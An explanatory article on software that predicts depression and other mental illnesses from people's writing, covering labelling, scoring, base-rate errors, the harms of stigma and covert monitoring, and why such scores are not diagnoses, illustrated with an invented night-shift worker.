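# Harms of predicting mental health from language: stigma, inappropriate monitoring and mistaking a prediction for a diagnosis

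## How a model turns writing into a mental health score

Mental health prediction from language uses software to estimate, from what a person writes or says, whether they have or will develop a mental disorder or one of its symptoms. The text can be social media posts, text messages, diaries, transcripts of doctors' visits or conversations with a chatbot. Researchers have worked mostly on depression and suicide risk, and less often on schizophrenia, eating disorders, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

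Language is a reasonable source of evidence about mental health because clinicians use it too. According to *Introducing ELLIPS* (2024), the diagnostic criteria for many psychiatric conditions include symptoms that clinicians infer mainly from how a patient uses language. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, give disorganized speech in psychosis and increased talkativeness in mania as examples.

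Researchers analysed language for signs of mental illness before social media existed. *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1982 study that told patients with depression from patients with paranoia by analysing their speech. Prediction from social media began in 2013, and this paper, which estimated people's risk of depression from a year of their Twitter posts, was among the first. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) counted 75 studies that predicted mental health from social media up to 2018, 37 of them on depression and 30 using Twitter.

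### Collecting text and attaching labels

Joan, an invented person, is 34, works nights at a parcel depot and posts several times a day on a public account. At ten past four one morning she writes, "Up till four again. I can't face my phone and I don't know why I bother."

A developer who wants to estimate whether Joan is depressed starts by collecting her posts. De Choudhury and her co-authors collected a year of posts from each person, an average of more than 4,500 per person. Many researchers exclude accounts with too few posts.

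To teach the software what depression looks like in writing, the developer needs a training set, which is text from many people other than Joan, with each person labeled as depressed or not. The labels come from one of three sources.

The easiest training labels to collect are proxy labels, which stand in for a diagnosis. A program searches for people who have posted "I was diagnosed with depression", or takes everyone who writes in a depression forum. Owen (2024), in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, describes an early search of this kind that found more than 5,000 Twitter users without using questionnaires. Nobody could check whether the users' statements were true. De Choudhury (2025), in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, explains that proxies are appealing because recruiting patients is slow, raises privacy problems and requires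 clinical partners. But models trained on proxies did poorly when her group tested them on real patients.

The next source is questionnaires, most commonly the PHQ-9, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27, and researchers usually count 10 or more as a positive screen. The 2013 Twitter study used a different questionnaire, with 20 items and a maximum score of 60. It used a cutoff of 22 because earlier research had found that the usual 16 produced many false positives. According to the paper, all 476 people in the final sample had reported a recent diagnosis of depression, but only 171 scored 22 or more. The study used the other 305 as examples of people with little or no sign of depression.

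Clinical diagnoses are the most expensive and rarest source of labels. Only one of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed took its labels from diagnostic codes in health records.

If Joan had been in the training set, her label would have depended on how the researchers assigned labels. She has never posted that she was diagnosed with anything, so a search for posts like that would miss her. She could also be put in the comparison group, since 22 of the 75 studies drew their "healthy" examples from people who had not disclosed an illness. On the PHQ-9 she might score 13 and count as depressed. A doctor might instead conclude that she has a sleep disorder caused by night work.

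### Turning words into a score

A statistical model works on numbers, so developers next convert the text into features, which are measurable properties of the writing. They do this in four main ways.

The oldest method is to count words by category. The standard tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), matches each word against a dictionary of categories, such as negative emotion or personal pronouns, and calculates the percentage of the text that falls into each. Joan's post has 16 words, of which four ("I" three times and "my" once) are first-person singular pronouns, so that feature is 25%. The count is easy to inspect, but it ignores context, so "I'm dying" counts the same in a joke as in a confession.

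A model that treats "kill" and "myself" as separate words can miss what they mean together, a weakness that Owen notes in one system from 2019. Counting pairs and triples of words recovers some of that context, and so does using a neural network that processes each word along with its neighbours.

An embedding represents a whole passage as a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Joan's post would get a list similar to the one for "I keep ignoring calls and nothing seems worth the effort", though the two passages share hardly any words.

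The newest method is to prompt a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, told one to act as an experienced psychiatrist and return a decimal between 0 (low risk) and 1 (high risk), without giving it any examples to learn from. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, used prompts to extract readable factors linked to depression. An ordinary linear regression then turned those factors into a severity score, so that a clinician could see which ones had affected it.

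Features don't have to come from words. The 2013 study included an "insomnia index", which compared the number of posts a person made between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. with the number they made during the day. Joan, who works nights, would score high on it whatever her mood.

A common way to combine the features is logistic regression. Each feature x gets a weight w, and the model computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

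Training adjusts the constant b and the weights until people labelled "depressed" tend to score near 1 and everyone else near 0. In Chen and colleagues' word-count model, words about sadness and mental health pushed the score up, while a positive tone and words about family and leisure pushed it down. Suppose Joan scores 0.62. That ranks her above people who scored 0.5, but it means a 62% chance of depression only if someone has checked, on people like her, that about 62 in 100 of those who score 0.62 are depressed.

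### Choosing a threshold and measuring the errors

To act on the score, someone has to pick a threshold. The software would flag Joan at 0.5 but not at 0.7. The text doesn't determine the right threshold, because raising it reduces false alarms but leaves more people with the condition undetected.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The way a developer sets up the model can also shift the balance. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review, describes a study of 91 people's diaries in which a language model's sensitivity fell from 0.93 to 0.62 after the researchers trained it further on diary text. Its specificity after the training was 0.955.

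The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. It doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Someone who receives a flag usually wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. This depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all the people examined who have the condition. When the base rate is low, most flags can be wrong even if the AUC is good.

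Chen and colleagues ran four approaches on the same 1,108 recorded primary care visits. They counted patients who scored 10 or higher on the PHQ-9 as depressed, which gave a base rate of 23%.

| Approach | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC word counts with logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Embeddings with logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
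| Neural network trained on the transcripts | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Prompt to a large language model | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

With every approach, more than half of the flagged patients had scored below 10 on the questionnaire. Word counting, a much older technique, nearly matched the language model, but only when the transcript included the doctor's words. On the patient's words alone, its AUC fell to 0.56, hardly better than guessing, while the language model's stayed at 0.74. The patient-only result is more relevant to Joan, whose posts contain only her own words.

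Such figures also depend on which people the developer tests the model on. In *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) predicted daily PTSD severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the diaries of 20 people. When they split the entries at random, so the same people appeared in training and testing, the average error was 0.52, compared with 0.66 for a baseline that always predicted the training average. When they tested on people the model had no earlier data from, its error rose to 0.76, worse than the baseline's 0.62. The second test is closer to Joan's case, because she would be new to any model that scored her.

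### What large language models have changed

The largest change is that developers can now start with a written instruction, where they once needed labelled data from hundreds or thousands of people. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a severity index built on language models that run on local machines and need no labelled examples from the field. The paper applies the index to 469,692 Reddit posts.

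People have also begun to write to AI chatbots for mental health support. *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that 34% of 1,500 young adults surveyed in the United States had done so. People who do this tend to describe their sleep and mood at length, which is rare in a tweet.

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) estimated the PHQ-9 scores of people using the chatbot Ash from their first week of conversation. All the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Their model reached an AUC of 0.88, with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.64. Its estimates correlated at 0.67 with the real scores, against 0.29 to 0.39 in earlier work on Facebook posts and text messages, though the populations differ too much for a strict comparison.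 The model's flags were right 91% of the time, but flagging everybody would have been right about 80% of the time because so many of the users were above the cut-off. The model did badly at recognising people who were well, placing only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the minimal band.

*Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* concludes that such models screen for depression about as well as the PHQ-9 questionnaire does at a cut-off of 10. Leung and colleagues are more cautious about general-purpose language models in mental health care. Of the 66 studies they found, only seven collected data while the model was in use. The pooled sensitivity for GPT-4 was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.97. They judged the evidence too weak to support routine unsupervised use, including for diagnosis. The two conclusions are compatible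 because performing as well as a screening questionnaire is not enough to make a diagnosis.

### What a diagnosis involves

A diagnosis is a clinician's judgment, after assessing a person, that they meet the criteria for a disorder. Most mental illnesses have no reliable laboratory test. According to De Choudhury and colleagues, the clinician bases the diagnosis on the patient's own account, reports from relatives or friends, and a mental status examination, which is a structured assessment of areas such as the patient's speech, mood and thinking.

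To diagnose major depression, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, one of which must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impair the person's work, social life or other functioning. The clinician then has to rule out drugs and medical conditions, such as an underactive thyroid, as the cause, and check for a past manic episode, which would point to bipolar disorder. This can be hard even face to face. Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the Lines*, note that depression and dementia, the two most common neuropsychiatric disorders of old age, share enough symptoms to make them difficult to tell apart.

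The PHQ-9 total covers symptoms but not impairment or cause, so a model trained to reproduce it leaves those out too. Researchers sometimes call a positive screen a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe the 253 patients who scored 10 or more as having a "positive diagnosis".

### Three uses and three harms

How much the gap matters depends on what somebody does with the score. The mildest use is to estimate the mood of a population. *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations* (De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz, 2013) proposed doing this with Twitter. Nobody needs to know Joan's name, and random errors about individuals largely cancel out in an average, but systematic errors remain. In the Twitter index, signs of depression were 1.5 times as common among women as among men, compared with 1.3 times in surveys of formal diagnoses. Owen links the difference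 to women's greater emotional expressiveness.

Screening is a quick test that picks out people for a fuller assessment but does not settle whether they are ill. Joan's doctor might use a flag as a reason to ask how she has been sleeping. If the doctor does ask, a false alarm leads only to a conversation.

The most demanding use of a prediction is to act on one named person, for instance by alerting a parent, a school or the police. Tieleman and colleagues would like their model to spot users who are getting worse, but they acknowledge that it is not ready. The model put only 40% of severely depressed users in the severe band. Its average error on the PHQ-9 was about 4 points, nearly as large as the 5-point change that clinicians generally consider meaningful.

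Ganesan and colleagues warn that wrong inferences "may contribute to stigma, inappropriate monitoring, or decisions made without clinical context".

Stigma is prejudice against people with a mental illness. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) lists fear, blame and social distancing among its components. Prejudice from others is called public stigma, and prejudice that people turn on themselves is called self-stigma. For example, Joan would face public stigma if her supervisor passed her over for promotion because software rated her depressed.

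Monitoring a person's writing for signs of illness is inappropriate if they haven't agreed to it, or if it is longer or broader than any care they receive would justify. For example, the depot keeps scanning Joan's posts for a year after one flag and never tells her.

Treating a prediction as a diagnosis means acting on the score as though a clinician had assessed the person. For example, an insurer records "depression" in Joan's file because she scored 0.62, without anyone asking about her night shifts.

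A more accurate model would reduce only some of this harm. If Joan really were depressed, she would still lose the promotion because of the supervisor's prejudice, and the depot would still be reading her posts in secret.

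## Why a predicted score is not a diagnosis

Researchers who criticise mental health prediction mostly accept that language carries information about illness, but they object to treating Joan's score of 0.62 as if a clinician had assessed her. Their four main reasons vary in strength, and one is an equally strong objection to the questionnaires that doctors already use.

### Matching words to a label

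In 2018 a general practitioner watching television noticed a blemish on the face of Mark Lawrenson, a football commentator, and emailed the BBC. It was skin cancer, and Lawrenson had successful treatment. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies for the Diagnosis* (Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues, 2022) begins with this story and discusses what would follow if mental illness became visible in the same way. The doctor had only a suspicion, and confirming it took an examination that Lawrenson could have refused. Signs of mental illness also show in how people behave and talk, but a clinician confirms the illness by asking about thoughts and feelings, and the patient can refuse to answer. Software that scores a person's posts does not give them that choice.

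The model also uses different evidence from a clinician, who checks whether Joan meets a list of criteria. It weighs whichever words were associated with the label in its training data. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, studied the posts of emergency department patients. Words such as "tears", "cry", "I" and "my" were associated with a later record of depression. But the largest coefficient they report, 0.20, is for a cluster of words that includes "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". They attribute this to people with depression visiting emergency departments more often. The cluster is therefore a reasonable predictor, but surgery is not a symptom of depression, and someone who posts about her mother's operation would also get a higher score.

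Some of these associations look odd when written out. *Who is the "Human" in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Chancellor, Baumer and De Choudhury, 2019) quotes a study of suicide risk on Twitter whose model first counted words about achievement, then put anyone who used them at a rate above 1.46 in the "nonsuicidal" group.

Social media posts can help predict physical illnesses as well as depression. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* covers 999 patients and 21 categories of disease. Facebook language improved on predictions from demographic data in 18 of them, and worked particularly well for diabetes. Nobody would diagnose diabetes from Facebook posts, because a blood test can settle the matter. Most mental illnesses have no such test, so a prediction can more easily be mistaken for a diagnosis.

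A predictor can also have nothing to do with the illness. Loch and colleagues describe software that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did much worse on images from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise one X-ray machine, which stood in an intensive care unit full of high-risk patients. They also describe a measure of how closely the parts of a person's speech connect. It falls with some symptoms of psychosis, but it also rises with years of schooling, and adults who cannot read tell stories with a structure similar to that of preschool children's stories. A low value could therefore mean illness or a short education, and a clinician can ask questions to find out which.

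Skorburg and Friesen (2020), in *Ethical issues in text mining for mental health*, worry about research that removes the chance to ask the patient. They quote a team who hoped that speech analysis would take psychiatry "beyond reliance on self-report and clinical observation". A person who was once treated by force may not want to mention suicidal thoughts again, and a tool that infers those thoughts from other text overrides that choice. Patients also lose the chance to correct a wrong inference, as Joan could if a doctor asked why she was awake at four in the morning and she explained that she works nights.

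This argument is strongest against scores from unprompted posts and weakens once the software can ask questions. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* distinguishes unprompted Facebook statuses from written answers to direct questions about a person's depression or worry. A chatbot could go further and ask Joan about her shifts, which would be part of a clinical interview. Somebody would still have to check her thyroid and hear from her family, and the person making the diagnosis would have to weigh all the evidence.

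### The arithmetic of rare conditions

The positive predictive value follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of everyone examined whom the model flags correctly. The bottom line adds those whom it flags by mistake.

Suppose a model detects depression with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which would be a good result in this field. If it is run on 100,000 people and 10% of them are depressed, it flags 8,000 of the 10,000 who are depressed. It also flags 5% of the 90,000 who are not, which is 4,500 people, so 64% of the 12,500 flags are correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a smaller share of the flags would be correct for a rarer condition.

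| Base rate | People with the condition | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

At the lowest base rate, more than 98% of flagged people do not have the condition. Even perfect sensitivity would add only 20 correct flags. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.92% for half the flags to be correct.

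This problem can be easy to miss in research papers because many researchers test on roughly equal numbers of ill and well people. Skorburg and Friesen describe a 2018 model of suicide risk by Coppersmith and colleagues, which used data from 418 people who had attempted suicide and 418 matched controls. With a false positive rate of 10%, the model caught between 70% and 85% of those who went on to make an attempt, and its developers thought this precise enough to be useful in clinics. Almost nine in ten flags would be correct in that evenly split group, but fewer than one in 100 would be correct in a population where one person in 1,000 attempts suicide during the period.

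Balanced training data also distorts the score. Eickman interviewed a researcher for *Investigating the Data Management and Practices of Computing Researchers* about a common technique that adds artificial examples of the rarer group. The researcher said that a clinician who reads "20%" for a very rare disease takes it as a reason to investigate. After rebalancing, the number no longer has that meaning.

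The correction is simple if somebody knows both base rates. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of the condition in the real population / odds in the training data)

Joan's score of 0.62 gives odds of 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.63. Suppose half the people in the training data were depressed, but only 10% of people like Joan are. The odds of depression are then 1 in the training data and 1/9 among people like her, so her corrected odds are 1.63 × 1/9, or about 0.18. That is a probability of about 15%.

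Repeated monitoring gives the software more chances to be wrong. If a model with a specificity of 95% rescored a healthy person every month, and each month's error were independent, it would have a 46% chance of flagging them at least once in a year. Real errors tend to repeat for the same people. Software that mistook night work for insomnia would flag Joan, who works nights, month after month, but not her day-shift colleagues.

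Predictions made without software are often wrong too. According to Loch and colleagues, 76% of people who meet psychiatrists' criteria for high risk of psychosis never develop a psychotic disorder. Language analysis might do better. In small studies it identified 80% to 90% of the people who later became ill, and Loch and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of the Pap smear, the routine test for cervical cancer, which has a false positive rate of around 20%. If 24% of the people tested went on to develop a psychotic disorder, and language analysis correctly classified 80% of those who did and 80% of those who didn't, about 56% of the people it flagged would develop one.

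Health services accept the Pap smear's false alarms and worry more about the cancers it misses. Loch and colleagues do not think the same tolerance applies to psychosis, because the label brings stigma and doctors are unsure how to intervene at that stage. The formula gives the number of false alarms, but how many are acceptable depends on what happens to the people who receive them.

### What happens after the score

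A doctor who diagnoses a patient with depression has to discuss it with them, suggest treatment or explain why none is needed, and defend the decision if it proves wrong. Nobody has to do these things when a model gives the same person a depression score of 0.62. The score can stay in a database or go to someone who has no idea what to do with it.

Having a clinician review a predicted score may not supply the judgment it lacks. Loch and colleagues argue that when a program gives no reasons, physicians tend to agree with it to protect themselves from legal and financial liability. The patient then has a diagnosis that the doctor approved but did not really make.

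Skorburg and Friesen add that a prediction helps a patient only if treatment can follow. They contrast melanoma, where early detection clearly helps, with schizophrenia, where the recovery rate has stayed at 13% for decades and experts disagree about whether long-term antipsychotic drugs do more good than harm. A young person who learned that she would probably develop psychosis might get a frightening label and little help. Depression is a better candidate for prediction because it is treatable, which is one reason Eichstaedt and colleagues give for studying it.

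The law also treats a predicted score and a diagnosis differently. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information from clinical settings. Skorburg and Friesen note that it does not protect a suicide risk score that someone computes from public posts. Eichstaedt and colleagues raise the possibility that running an algorithm could turn ordinary posts into protected health information. Much would depend on who ran it, because a hospital already has duties of confidentiality to its patients, and Joan is not a patient of the depot that employs her.

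Skorburg and Friesen describe Receptiviti, a company that analysed employees' emails and Slack messages to tell employers how happy their staff were. The company said it reported only on groups. Its methods grew out of academic research on pronouns and mood, and Skorburg and Friesen doubt that the ethics committee for that research could have foreseen this use.

A diagnosis does not guarantee care either. Eichstaedt and colleagues cite estimates that only 13% to 49% of Americans with depression receive even minimally adequate treatment. An organisation can also attach a next step to a score, for example by having a nurse telephone everyone above the threshold. So this argument counts against particular deployments more than against the models. Official advice already makes access to care a condition for other tests. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening adults for depression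 where accurate diagnosis, treatment and follow-up are available.

### "Patients" who never saw a doctor

The wording of research papers can blur the line between a score and a diagnosis before anyone uses a model in practice. Chancellor and colleagues searched 41 journals and conferences, followed up references, and found 55 papers, published up to 2017, that predicted individuals' mental health from social media. One researcher read every paper and marked each term used for the people in it. Most terms that appeared in more than one paper fell into five groups.

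| Way of describing people | Examples, with the number of papers using each |
|---|---|
| As patients or disorders | patient (17), depressed (9), sufferer (9), normal (3) |
| As social media | user (55), post (25), account (14) |
| As research subjects | population (29), control (21), participant (16) |
| As data | data (31), sample (25), data point (2) |
| As people | person or people (47), individual (40) |

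None of the 55 papers recruited people through a clinic, but 17 called them patients. One used "long-term patients" throughout for 200 people whose blogs were tagged "depression" on a Japanese health site. Another called people who posted in a Reddit forum about anxiety the "Anxiety group". Anxiety can be a passing feeling, a symptom of another disorder or a disorder itself, and a person may join such a forum to support someone else.

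The word "control" is also misleading. In an experiment, researchers check that people in the control group do not have the condition, but most of these papers took random users and assumed they were well. If 10% of users are depressed, a "control" group of 1,000 people includes about 100 who are depressed, and the model learns to treat their writing as a sign of health.

In many papers, researchers also labeled a single message as distressed and then wrote about detecting depressed people, without acknowledging the shift from a post to a person. According to Chancellor and colleagues, no paper in the collection showed that one moment of distress in one post could reveal urgent risk or a lasting disorder. Joan's four-in-the-morning post would be such a moment.

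Of the 55 papers, 46 used four or five of these vocabularies, sometimes within a sentence. Authors tended to write about people who suffer and need help in their introductions and about samples in the technical sections, and a few wrote of "harvesting" data. The few papers that mostly used one or two vocabularies tended to discuss ethics, privacy and possible harm more. Chancellor and colleagues fear that mixing vocabularies makes it easier to forget that the data came from people, and that terms such as "normal" add to stigma when journalists repeat them.

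They write as insiders, since two of the three have papers in the collection. They studied the wording but did not measure its effect on readers, so the claim about stigma is untested. The practical risk is easier to see. A hospital manager who reads that a model identifies "patients with depression" may buy it to use on patients, although its developers tested it on bloggers.

The habit has continued since the period they studied. In 2026, Chen and colleagues called questionnaire scores a "positive diagnosis". Chancellor and colleagues want researchers to state what each label stands for and to work with clinicians, and they reject a list of approved words as a remedy. *Disordering Datasets* (2023) extends the criticism to how datasets are built, which it describes as out of step with the social complexity of mental health care.

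### Do clinicians agree with each other?

Defenders of prediction can reply that diagnosis is an unreliable standard too. Fifty years ago, a US–UK project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes how such findings led to the explicit criteria in modern diagnostic manuals.

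The criteria did not remove the disagreement. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its manual, DSM-5, it tested the new definitions at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual way, and neither knew of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives their agreement as kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by luck:

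kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 |

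Depression, the condition that researchers most often try to predict, had one of the lowest kappas, ranging from 0.13 at one site to 0.42 at another. In a clinic where 30% of patients receive the diagnosis, a kappa of 0.28 means that when one clinician diagnoses major depression, a second will do so about half the time. For PTSD, at the base rates in the trials, the second clinician will agree about 80% of the time. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, calls the result for depression "obviously a problem".

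Agreement between clinicians appeared higher in other trials. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* reports that it was substantial for depression when clinicians used the World Health Organization's newer guidelines. But *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* points out that two clinicians attended the same interview in those studies, so they heard the same answers, whereas clinicians in the DSM-5 trials interviewed patients separately.

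Much of the DSM-5 disagreement was probably about which label to use, since most patients had several conditions at once. The researchers describe a case in which one clinician records depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while the other decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. Both think the patient is ill, but their disagreement over depression lowers its kappa. The researchers also suggest that one interview may not be enough for some diagnoses, since new information comes out in the next one.

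These figures would justify treating a score as a diagnosis if models did better against some independent standard, but researchers usually judge the models by those same diagnoses or by questionnaires. If two clinicians would disagree about Joan, a model trained on one clinician's decisions cannot show which of them is right. A standard that could show this would have to come from elsewhere, such as the course of the illness or the response to treatment.

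Consistency is not enough to make a score a diagnosis either. Software can give Joan's post the same score every time, while two clinicians might disagree about her. But as the field trial researchers point out, doctors can agree perfectly about who has a fever without having identified a disease. Clinicians' disagreement is a good reason to be modest about diagnoses and to expect noise in any model trained on them.

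### Questionnaires and the case for screening

The next reply is that the base-rate argument is correct but applies equally to questionnaires. A questionnaire with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would produce the numbers in the table above, yet doctors use questionnaires and few people think they should stop.

They can do so because a positive questionnaire leads to another assessment. Suppose the 12,500 people flagged at the 10% base rate take a second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently. It would correctly flag 6,400 of the 8,000 who are ill and wrongly flag 225 of the 4,500 who are well, so about 97% of the people still flagged would have the condition. The two tests together would miss 3,600 of the 10,000 who are ill. At the 0.1% base rate, the second test would leave 64 correct flags and 250 false ones, so about four in five of the people still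 flagged would be well. Screening in stages therefore works better for common conditions than for rare ones, whether the first stage is a questionnaire or a language model.

This reply supports using prediction for screening but not for diagnosis, since a doctor who diagnosed depression from a questionnaire total alone would be making the same mistake. Joan also knows when she is filling in a questionnaire, the questions are about the symptoms, and she can leave it blank. A model that read her posts would need her permission to have the same standing as the questionnaire.

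### Models trained on medical records

The defenders' strongest evidence comes from studies that replaced proxy labels with diagnoses from health care. Eichstaedt and colleagues approached 11,224 patients in an emergency department in one American city. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social media, and 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook so that the researchers could collect their posts. Among them, 114 had a code for depression in their records and had written at least 500 words before it first appeared. The researchers matched each of these patients with five who had no such code, to imitate a realistic base rate of about 17%, and used only posts from before the date of the first depression code.

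The model's AUC was 0.69. It was 0.72 with posts from only the six months before the diagnosis, and 0.62 with posts that stopped three months before it. The model did about as well as screening surveys when the researchers judged both against diagnoses in official records. But the survey figures came from a separate study of 1,551 elderly people, while the average Facebook participant was 30. A survey result would also have counted as wrong if it correctly identified depression that no doctor had noticed.

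Parts of the study's design made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers removed 40 people with related diagnoses, such as recurrent depression, bipolar disorder or PTSD, from the pool of possible comparison patients, along with 36 who took antidepressants without a depression code. Those exclusions make sense for creating clearly distinct groups, but a working system would have to score those people too, and they are the ones it would be most likely to misclassify.

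Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledge that a depression code in a patient's record might reflect only the patient's own report of past depression, with no clinical assessment. They also argue for their method on the grounds that doctors miss a great deal of depression, which means that some of the comparison patients were probably depressed without a code. The model learned to predict who gets a record of depression, which depends partly on who sees a doctor and what the doctor writes down.

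Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, studied 223 people, some with clinically confirmed schizophrenia spectrum or mood disorders and the rest healthy volunteers. Using confirmed diagnoses as labels makes a model's predictions more trustworthy, but a prediction about a new person is still not an assessment of that person.

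Eichstaedt and colleagues propose their model as a first step, not as a diagnosis. It would pick out people to complete a questionnaire or see a clinician, and only with their consent. Eichstaedt's policy brief for Stanford HAI, *AI-Enabled Depression Prediction Using Social Media* (2021), also presents it as a new screening method. In a press release on Medical Xpress, Eichstaedt said that the tool "raises yellow flags".

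Some research on psychosis has made claims closer to diagnosis. The team that hoped to move beyond self-report interviewed 34 young people at high risk. Five later became psychotic, and the team's program classified all 34 correctly. Skorburg and Friesen report that a larger study with a different interview method reached 83% accuracy. Even in the study with perfect results, the participants had already sought help and clinicians had already judged them to be at risk. The researchers then assessed them every three months for up to two and a half years, and those assessments determined who had become psychotic and whether the program's predictions were correct.

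## Tests against clinical patients and validated questionnaires

A model trained on proxy labels can look accurate just because researchers test it on more proxy labels. A harder test uses people whose condition was established without reading their posts, through a clinical assessment or a questionnaire validated against diagnoses. Few researchers have done this. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, 2023) reviewed 164 papers that predicted mental health from tweets and found 119 data sets described in enough detail to assess. Only 16 had labels from outside the posts. Twelve of these used questionnaires or people's own accounts of when they had been ill, and four covered people who had died by suicide, identified from news reports or through their families. Researchers built 80 of the other data sets by searching for keywords or statements of a diagnosis, and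 in 26 of those they did not check the results by hand.

### Testing schizophrenia models on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, measured how much accuracy models trained on proxy labels lose when tested on patients. They trained three models to recognise schizophrenia from tweets, each with a type of label used in earlier research. For the follower model, they assumed that 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's Twitter account had schizophrenia. The self-report model used 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis. For the checked model, two psychiatrists read such tweets with the ten posts before and after each, and kept 153 people whose statements they judged genuine. The comparison groups were Twitter users with similar numbers of posts and followers who had not mentioned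 schizophrenia.

Ernala and colleagues also recruited 88 patients from psychiatric departments, whose diagnoses clinicians had confirmed with a structured interview, and 55 volunteers whom clinicians had screened and found healthy. Everyone shared their Facebook or Twitter archive. The researchers trained a fourth model, the patient model, on most of these archives and held back those of 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers to test all four models.

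They tested each model by cross-validation and on the 29 held-back people. In cross-validation, researchers train a model on most of their data and test it on the rest, then repeat this with a different part held back. A model can do well on this by learning quirks of the data set. The test on the 29 people measured external validity, or whether a model still works on people and settings outside its training data.

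| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 test people | Patients flagged, out of 20 | Healthy people flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower model | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report model | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Checked model | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patient model | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The follower model had the best result in cross-validation but the worst on real patients, where its AUC of 0.20 was much worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would have produced an AUC of 0.80, nearly as good as the patient model's.

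The psychiatrists' checking raised the AUC, but only to chance level. The checked model caught more patients than the patient model did because it flagged almost everyone, including eight of the nine healthy volunteers. It classified 16 of the 29 people correctly, whereas flagging all 29 would have classified 20 correctly.

### The people the models got wrong

Ernala and colleagues read posts by some of the people the models misclassified. One healthy volunteer had joked about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes and about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill". In the follower model, "mental", "health" and "illness" all strongly raised the score, so it flagged this person as having schizophrenia. Another volunteer often used "creepy", "hell", "jesus" and "help" in casual conversation and when discussing pop culture. The checked model had learned those words from people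 describing their symptoms and asking for support, and flagged this volunteer too.

The models also missed some patients. The follower model classified a patient who swore a lot as healthy because swearing was more common in its comparison group. The checked model missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies because it detected no signs of schizophrenia in those posts.

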